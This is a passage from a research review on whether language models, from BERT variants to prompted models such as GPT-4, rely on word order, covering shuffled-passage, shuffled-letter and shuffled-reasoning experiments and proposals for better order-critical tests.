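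In Sugawara and colleagues' sample, the model kept 15 of its 20 correct answers, or 75%, after shuffling. That rate could hold for the whole dataset only if almost no wrong answers became right after shuffling. Some should become right by luck alone, so the share of correct answers kept across the dataset is probably lower.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, a separate study from the one on shuffled pretraining, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI sentence pair, scrambling both sentences so that no word kept its place. They found that shuffling can raise RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 90.5% to 98.7%.

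The higher figure counts a pair as correct if the model labels any one of its 100 shuffles correctly. Picking out that shuffle requires already knowing the right label, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. A program that chose among the three labels at random would score even higher, about 100%, because its chance of missing the right label on every shuffle is $(2/3)^{100}$, which is practically zero.

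Their other figures describe the effect of shuffling much better. RoBERTa labelled 70.7% of shuffles correctly when it had got the intact pair right, and 38.3% when it had got the intact pair wrong but at least one shuffle right. Together these give an average accuracy of about 67% on shuffled pairs, which is some 23 points lower than on intact pairs but still far above the 33% expected from guessing.

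These figures also show that RoBERTa does more than count words. A program that only counted words would give the same label to every shuffle of a pair, so the shares would be 100% and 0% instead of 70.7% and 38.3%. RoBERTa did better on shuffles that kept more neighbouring words together, but it still labelled about 66% correctly among those that kept the fewest. It also did better when words ended up near the parts of speech that usually surround them, which did not help the older networks in the study. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the model partly reconstructs the structure of the sentence.

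Pham and colleagues ran a similar test on six GLUE tasks with two labels each. They selected examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classified correctly when intact, balanced the two labels, and shuffled one sentence in each example. If $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling, their word-order sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - 50},$$

which is 0 if every answer stays correct and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. QNLI scored 0.21 and RTE 0.49. On five of the tasks, 75 to 90% of the correct answers survived.

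The sixth task, CoLA, which scored 0.99, tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell to 50.7% because the models labelled most shuffled sentences ungrammatical. That is a sensible answer, but it counted as wrong for the half that had been grammatical before the shuffle. Accuracy at chance can therefore come from consistent and confident answers rather than guessing.

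On the other five tasks, average confidence fell by only about two percentage points. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to measure confidence in whichever label the model chose. On CoLA, confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95 while accuracy halved. To find out whether shuffling weakened the evidence for the right answer, one would have to track the probability of that answer on each example.

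### What should a good reader do with scrambled text?

Pham and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands language should reject a shuffled sentence if it has a way to do so, and otherwise perform at chance. Sinha and colleagues give a reason from the philosophy of language. On one influential view, understanding a sentence means knowing the conditions under which it would be true. A scrambled sentence has no such conditions, so nothing can follow from it or contradict it.

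The redundancy account implies that a good reader may still answer correctly when the passage is shuffled. Chen and colleagues point out that "Is chasing two balls the cat" remains understandable. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in which English and Russian speakers worked out which of two nouns was the subject of a simple sentence without being told the word order.

The disagreement is partly about the reader's task. A reader judging whether a text makes sense should reject a scrambled one. But RACE requires a choice among four options, and a reader who finds "admiration" and "individually" in the passage has some evidence for one of them. Choosing at random would ignore that evidence, so scoring above chance on shuffled exam passages is not by itself a sign of poor comprehension.

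A good reader should be less sure of an answer based on scrambled text, so high confidence is harder to defend than a stable score. After shuffling, Pham and colleagues' models were right on 83% of the QQP examples, but their average confidence was 0.96. The gap would probably be wider on ordinary examples, because Pham and colleagues had selected ones that the models answered correctly before shuffling.

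This overconfidence does not seem necessary for high accuracy. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the labels when a pair was scrambled. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs stayed at about 91%. But this training may not change how RoBERTa reads normal sentences, as with the models that learned to reject shuffled passages.

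### Better tests

The most direct test uses order-critical questions on intact text. For example, "Does marijuana cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause marijuana?" contain the same words but ask different things. When both versions are readable, a wrong answer cannot be due to unfamiliar gibberish. Pham and colleagues found that models trained on QQP often judge a real question and its shuffled version to be duplicates.

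Such pairs should be scored together, with credit only when both answers are right. If a model gives the same answer to "Who lent the bicycle?" whether Ann lent it to Beth or Beth to Ann, it gets 50% of the questions right but 0% of the pairs. Random guessing between the two names would get 25% of the pairs. Both versions should also be equally plausible, so Ann and Beth are a better choice than marijuana and cancer, where a model could use general knowledge to reject the idea that cancer causes marijuana.

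Pham and colleagues came close to this test by swapping two random nouns in a sentence. On the five tasks other than CoLA, between 86% and 98% of the answers stayed the same. They take this as further evidence of insensitivity but did not check whether each swap changed the correct answer, so some of the unchanged answers may have been right.

For shuffled passages, results for each question would show more than an average score, because different patterns of answers can produce the same average. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time over 100 shuffles of every passage. It might always be right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, which would suggest that the words alone determine its answers. Or it might be right on about 70 of the 100 shuffles for every question, which would suggest that its answers depend on which words happen to end up near each other.

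Elazar and colleagues also keep the text readable. They pair a question with a passage from a different example and check whether the model changes its answer. On SQuAD 2.0, the answer should become "no answer". This test can detect a model that answers without using the passage, but not one that uses only the passage's keywords, because changing the passage changes its words as well as its sentences.

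Training can show whether greater sensitivity to order helps. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on each task, Pham and colleagues trained it to detect sentences in which two random words had changed places. The models' sensitivity scores rose to between 1.5 and 1.9 times their previous values, but accuracy hardly changed:

| Task | Normal fine-tuning | With order training, average of five runs | With order training, best run |
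|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 80.62 | 80.75 | 81.08 |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 72.20 | 73.21 | 74.73 |
| QNLI (accuracy, %) | 92.57 | 92.71 | 93.08 |
| QQP (accuracy, %) | 91.12 | 91.19 | 91.31 |
| MRPC (accuracy, %) | 87.25 | 87.31 | 88.73 |
| SST-2 (accuracy, %) | 94.50 | 94.22 | 94.50 |

The average gain on SQuAD 2.0 is 0.13 points, so the results are only weak evidence that ordinary models miss useful information about word order. Either word order seldom helps on these tasks, or the training taught the models to detect misplaced words more than to use word order to interpret meaning.

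Panda, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Shuffled-token Detection for Refining Pre-trained RoBERTa*, trained RoBERTa to mark which words in a paragraph had moved. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 70.4% on RTE and fell from 94.6% to 92% on SST-2. This kind of training seems to help most on the tasks that depend most on word order. RTE also had the largest gain in Pham and colleagues' experiment, and it is the task where Chen and colleagues found nearly random answers for sentences whose order is hard to recover.

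The table sets out which conclusions the main kinds of result support.

| Observation | Permitted conclusion | Forbidden conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A model reliably answers a question from both the intact and the shuffled passage | The question is solvable without word order | The model ignores word order in intact passages |
| A model answers correctly from the intact passage but not from the shuffled one | This model failed on this scrambled text | The question requires word order, or the model understood the intact passage |
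| Total accuracy barely changes | Gains and losses nearly cancel out | The model gave the same answers with the same confidence |
| At least one of many shuffles gets the right answer | The model's answer can vary with the arrangement | Shuffling makes the model more accurate |
| Accuracy falls to chance | The model's correct answers did not survive this shuffle | The dataset has no shortcuts, or the model is guessing |
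| People cannot restore the order of a shuffled passage | People who answer correctly are probably not relying on the restored order | No model can restore any of it |
| A model gets both versions of many order-critical questions right | The model uses word order on those questions | The model uses word order on every question, or understands whole passages |

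## Do newer large language models also answer from shuffled text?

Nearly all the models discussed so far are fine-tuned relatives of BERT. Large language models such as GPT-4 instead answer questions from a prompt, which changes what a shuffle test measures. They need no training on RACE, so they have less chance to learn the habits of its option writers. But their pretraining text may include the benchmark, and then a few distinctive words could be enough for them to recall the answer, even from a thoroughly shuffled passage.

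Unlike BERT, a prompted model can also compare the options and write out its reasoning before it answers. When GPT-4 received a maths problem with scrambled letters in one 2023 experiment, it began its reply with "First, let's rewrite the question with the words unscrambled" and then reached the right answer. BERT would have to do any unscrambling internally, in a single pass.

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that shuffled the words of passages from RACE, or any other standard reading benchmark, and tested a current model on the questions. The closest evidence comes from two older experiments and from recent ones that shuffle something other than a passage.

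### Scrambled stories and scrambled letters

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) used very short stories whose characters don't mean exactly what they say. In one, Dan breaks his mother's vase and tells her the dog knocked it over. The researchers shuffled either the story's sentences or all its words, but left the question ("Why has Dan responded in such a way?") and the answer options readable. The correct option, that Dan doesn't want his mother to be angry, is easy to guess from the words "vase", "dog" and "mother".

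The three models the researchers tested, the largest being OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did reasonably well on most tasks but not on metaphors. In a separate test, the researchers removed the story and kept only the character's remark, and accuracy on metaphors fell relatively little. The models probably needed the remark itself, such as "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts", and shuffling the words breaks up the remark.

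Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) came closer to a reading test in *Unnatural Error Correction*, but they scrambled the letters inside each word and kept the words in order. One of their datasets was DREAM, the collection of exam dialogues with three options per question. As a baseline, they replaced the letters with random ones, leaving almost nothing to read.

| Model (accuracy on DREAM, %) | Intact | Scrambled, first and last letters kept | All letters scrambled | Random letters | Dialogue's contribution kept, all letters scrambled |
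|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 46.5 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 26.1 | 29% |
| Llama-2-70B | 93.3 | 84.4 | 54.3 | 47.9 | 14% |

The last column uses the same calculation as the passage's contribution on RACE, but the baseline is the score with random letters instead of the score with no passage. GPT-3.5's 29% is too high because its baseline is below the 33% expected from guessing. With 33% as the baseline, the figure is about 21%.

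DREAM's dialogues may have been in GPT-4's training data, since the dataset dates from 2019. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on 346 questions about news from March to August 2023. Its accuracy was 97.7% with the original news text, 93.4% when all the letters were scrambled, and 62.1% without the information in the text. The scrambled text therefore still provided 88% of the accuracy gain that the original provided. Memory of the text is unlikely to explain this result.

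Reconstruction is a better explanation. When Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to restore the scrambled news sentences, it removed about 95% of the errors, measured by the number of single-letter edits needed to recover the original. Letters are easier to put back in order than words because few arrangements of them spell a word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of BERT, reports that relatively few English words become identical when their letters are scrambled, and that those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually differ enough in meaning for context to tell them apart. But the words of "Ann lent Beth a bicycle" can also be arranged as "Beth lent Ann a bicycle", and context doesn't show which is the original. GPT-4's success with scrambled letters therefore doesn't show that it could answer questions that depend on word order when the words are shuffled.

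### Shuffling a model's own reasoning

Several experiments from 2026 shuffle the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three open models write out their reasoning ten times for each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then altered the reasoning, put it back into the prompt after the problem, and added "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer immediately.

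The models had to answer immediately because a model that can keep writing may solve the problem again. With its earlier reasoning deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% right when it could write freely and 0% when it had to answer immediately. A shuffle test on reading passages would need a similar precaution.

| Reasoning text in the prompt (accuracy on AIME 2025, %) | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
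|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

According to the paper's summary, shuffling the words "retains 62%–89% accuracy". These percentages are the models' accuracy after shuffling, not the share of their original accuracy that they keep. Two of the models lose no accuracy, and GPT-OSS keeps about two thirds of the accuracy its reasoning added.

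Performance on shuffled reasoning is much more robust than BERT's on shuffled exam passages, but the task is also much easier, because the reasoning usually contains the answer. The answer to one problem, a sum of certain number bases, is 70. The reasoning includes "21+49 = 70" and then repeats "Thus answer 70", so 70 still appears several times after the words are shuffled.

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested how much this matters by masking every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3% when the text was otherwise intact, and to 71.3% when its lines were also shuffled. The model can therefore often answer correctly when the answer isn't stated, but masking 70 still leaves "21+49", which only has to be added up. They don't report results for masking the answer and shuffling all the words, which would be the most useful combination.

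However, GPT-OSS does not just pick the most frequent candidate answer. Adding the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared did not lower its accuracy on word-shuffled reasoning, which was 62.2% without the false answers and 64.9% with the most.

The token shuffle may cause the collapse by breaking up short calculations. The word shuffle leaves them whole if a "word" is anything between two spaces, since "21+49" and "21+7=28;" then each count as one word. The result may therefore reflect what counts as a word in mathematics more than the role of word order in English.

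The random-word result is harder to interpret. Chen, Liao and colleagues say they drew the words according to their frequency in the reasoning text. If they drew them from the same piece of reasoning, 70 would appear about as often as before, so the result should be much like that of a word shuffle, and a score near zero would be very surprising. If they pooled the reasoning from all the problems, this problem's answer would usually be missing, which would explain the score. In that case the comparison shows only that the model needs words from the right problem.

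Results on other tasks also suggest that AIME is an unusually favourable case. The table shows the share of the reasoning's contribution that remains when all its words are shuffled. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and CodeElo contains programming problems.

| Share kept after word shuffle | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 100% | 55% | none |
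| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | all | 71% | 43% |

A programming answer is itself an ordered text, so a model whose draft has been shuffled has to work out the program again. Even shuffling whole lines lowers CodeElo accuracy by 2 to 10 points, although the paper claims a loss of less than half a point across all models and tasks. GPQA is closer to a reading test because the model chooses among written options. The GPQA shares are in the same range as BERT's on the multiple-choice reading datasets.

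### Restoring a few words at a time

A model that does well on word-shuffled reasoning could still benefit from word order. Wang and Wei (2026) measured how much order a model needs in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* One model wrote the reasoning, which they cut into blocks of $n$ words. They shuffled the blocks but kept the word order inside each one, and then the same model or a different one answered from the result. The table shows one of their eight model pairings, on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and on difficult mathematics problems without answer options.

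| Reasoning text in the prompt | MMLU-Pro (%) | MATH-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| Single words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Two-word blocks | 75.9 | 49.5 |
| Three-word blocks | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Five-word blocks | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| Eight-word blocks | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, shuffled single words provide 57% of the benefit of the intact reasoning. To measure what local order adds, Wang and Wei calculate

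$$GR(n) = \frac{A(n) - A_{\text{words}}}{A_{\text{sentences}} - A_{\text{words}}},$$

where $A(n)$ is accuracy with blocks of $n$ words, and the other two terms are accuracy with shuffled words and with shuffled sentences. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro this is (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6), or 63%.

Blocks of $n$ words preserve a share of $(n-1)/n$ of the pairs of neighbouring words, so even three-word blocks preserve two of every three pairs. On MMLU-Pro, blocks of two, three, five and eight words preserve 50%, 67%, 80% and 88% of the pairs, and recover 45%, 63%, 84% and 97% of the gap. Accuracy thus rises roughly in step with the share of pairs preserved. The order of the sentences adds almost nothing to accuracy, as with BERT on most reading datasets.

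Wang and Wei tested whether the second model was just copying the answer. Deleting sentences such as "therefore the answer is C" made little or no difference to accuracy, whether or not they also shuffled the remaining sentences. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6 to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages of about the same length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so general vocabulary about the subject is not enough either.

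The control most relevant to reading comprehension shuffled the question instead of the reasoning. Models then needed much longer blocks to recover half of the lost accuracy. Reasoning text repeats itself and points towards one conclusion, whereas a question may state each fact only once. An exam passage is longer and more repetitive than a question but, unlike the reasoning, isn't written to lead to the answer. So the results on shuffled reasoning probably overstate how well these models would answer from shuffled passages.

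### Reordering whole documents

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They put up to 20 documents in the prompt and rearranged the ones that contained the necessary facts. Putting those documents in the order of the reasoning steps, or in reverse, changed the accuracy of prompted models by about 2 points at most. After fine-tuning on the dataset, the changes were as large as 4.3 points, and every model did best when the documents followed the reasoning order.

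Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to the design of these models, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the document needed second comes first, the model processes it without the information that makes it relevant. Letting prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions, as in BERT, raised accuracy and generally made document order matter less.

Order can matter more when each statement depends on another. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested models on sets of statements in which people support or contradict one another. Shuffling the statements lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score but raised GPT-4o's. In one example, GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom, and the shuffle happened to put them in an order that suited this approach. GPT-4o also answered "yes" less often after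 the shuffle, which helped because "no" was more often correct. A score that stays the same or rises after shuffling may therefore reflect a change in how the model answers.

### Where word order clearly matters

If current models could easily put shuffled words back in order, shuffled passages would be little harder for them than intact ones. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* tests this ability on very short text, using every wrong order of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order. When answering directly, twelve models restored the accepted order 12% to 31% of the time. Writing out their reasoning first helped most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 62%. People succeeded 46.5% to 88.6% of the time, depending on the script.

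The models often gave a plausible meaning for an expression they could not put back in order. This supports the idea that a model can get useful information from shuffled text without reconstructing it. But the researchers tested the models between October 2025 and January 2026, and stronger models may do better. Ordinary sentences also contain grammatical clues that these short idioms lack.

The inside of a model also changes when words are shuffled. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 models, from BERT-type models to recent Llama and Qwen models, represent the same sentences. For each model, they calculated how far apart the vectors of every two sentences were. They then correlated these distances between pairs of models, so a high value means that two models treat the same sentences as similar.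 Finally, they altered the sentences given to one model in each pair:

| Sentences given to the second model | Agreement with the first |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.47 |
| Paraphrased | 0.44 |
| Words shuffled | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.21 |

Unlike a paraphrase, which expresses the same meaning in different words, a shuffle keeps the words but breaks up the sentence. The models' vectors evidently reflect more than vocabulary. In the first layer, though, shuffled sentences agreed almost as well as intact ones, so the effect of word order builds up over later layers.

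The same measure barely changed when Wu and Khosla swapped the subject and object, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", but adding or removing a negation lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. The drop for shuffled words may therefore come largely from the text no longer being a normal sentence, not from losing who did what to whom. However, the measure covers many unrelated sentences, and a small difference between two vectors could still be enough to answer "Who lent the bicycle?".

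Shuffling lowers accuracy far more when models have to predict a missing word. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one content word in each sentence and tested whether two multilingual BERT-type models could predict it without fine-tuning. In English, shuffling the sentence lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 1.6% for one model and from 30.3% to 0.6% for the other. Accuracy also fell close to zero in German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Feldman and colleagues warn that these results may not predict how fine-tuned models behave. Both models are also older than the prompted ones.

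### How the answer can stay the same

These results are compatible with stable answers because a multiple-choice question uses only a small part of what the model computes. Suppose a prompted model replies with a letter. Its last vector $h$ gives each letter $k$ a score $w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ is a learned vector for that letter. Shuffling the passage changes $h$ to $h + \delta$. The correct letter $c$ still wins if, for every other letter $k$,

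$$(w_c - w_k)\cdot h + (w_c - w_k)\cdot \delta > 0.$$

The first term is the correct answer's lead on the intact passage, and the second is the effect of the shuffle on that lead. As with BERT, the answer stays the same if the lead shrinks but stays positive. But the change $\delta$ can be very large without affecting the lead if it changes every letter's score by the same amount. Wu and Khosla's measure detects large changes in a model's vectors, but it doesn't show whether they affect the choice between four options.

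Shuffling lowers accuracy much more when the task is to fill in a missing word, partly because there are far more possible answers to choose from, as in extractive tasks. One of Feldman and colleagues' models has a vocabulary of about 250,000 words and pieces of words.

Wang and Wei found direct evidence that word order can change the correct answer's lead. They ran a model on word-shuffled reasoning and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from a run on three-word blocks. Replacing vectors in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in the lead between the two runs, while replacing them in later layers had much less effect. The model therefore processes the order of neighbouring words fairly early and uses it to favour the right answer. In this comparison, accuracy was 66.3% with shuffled words and 75.9% with three-word blocks.
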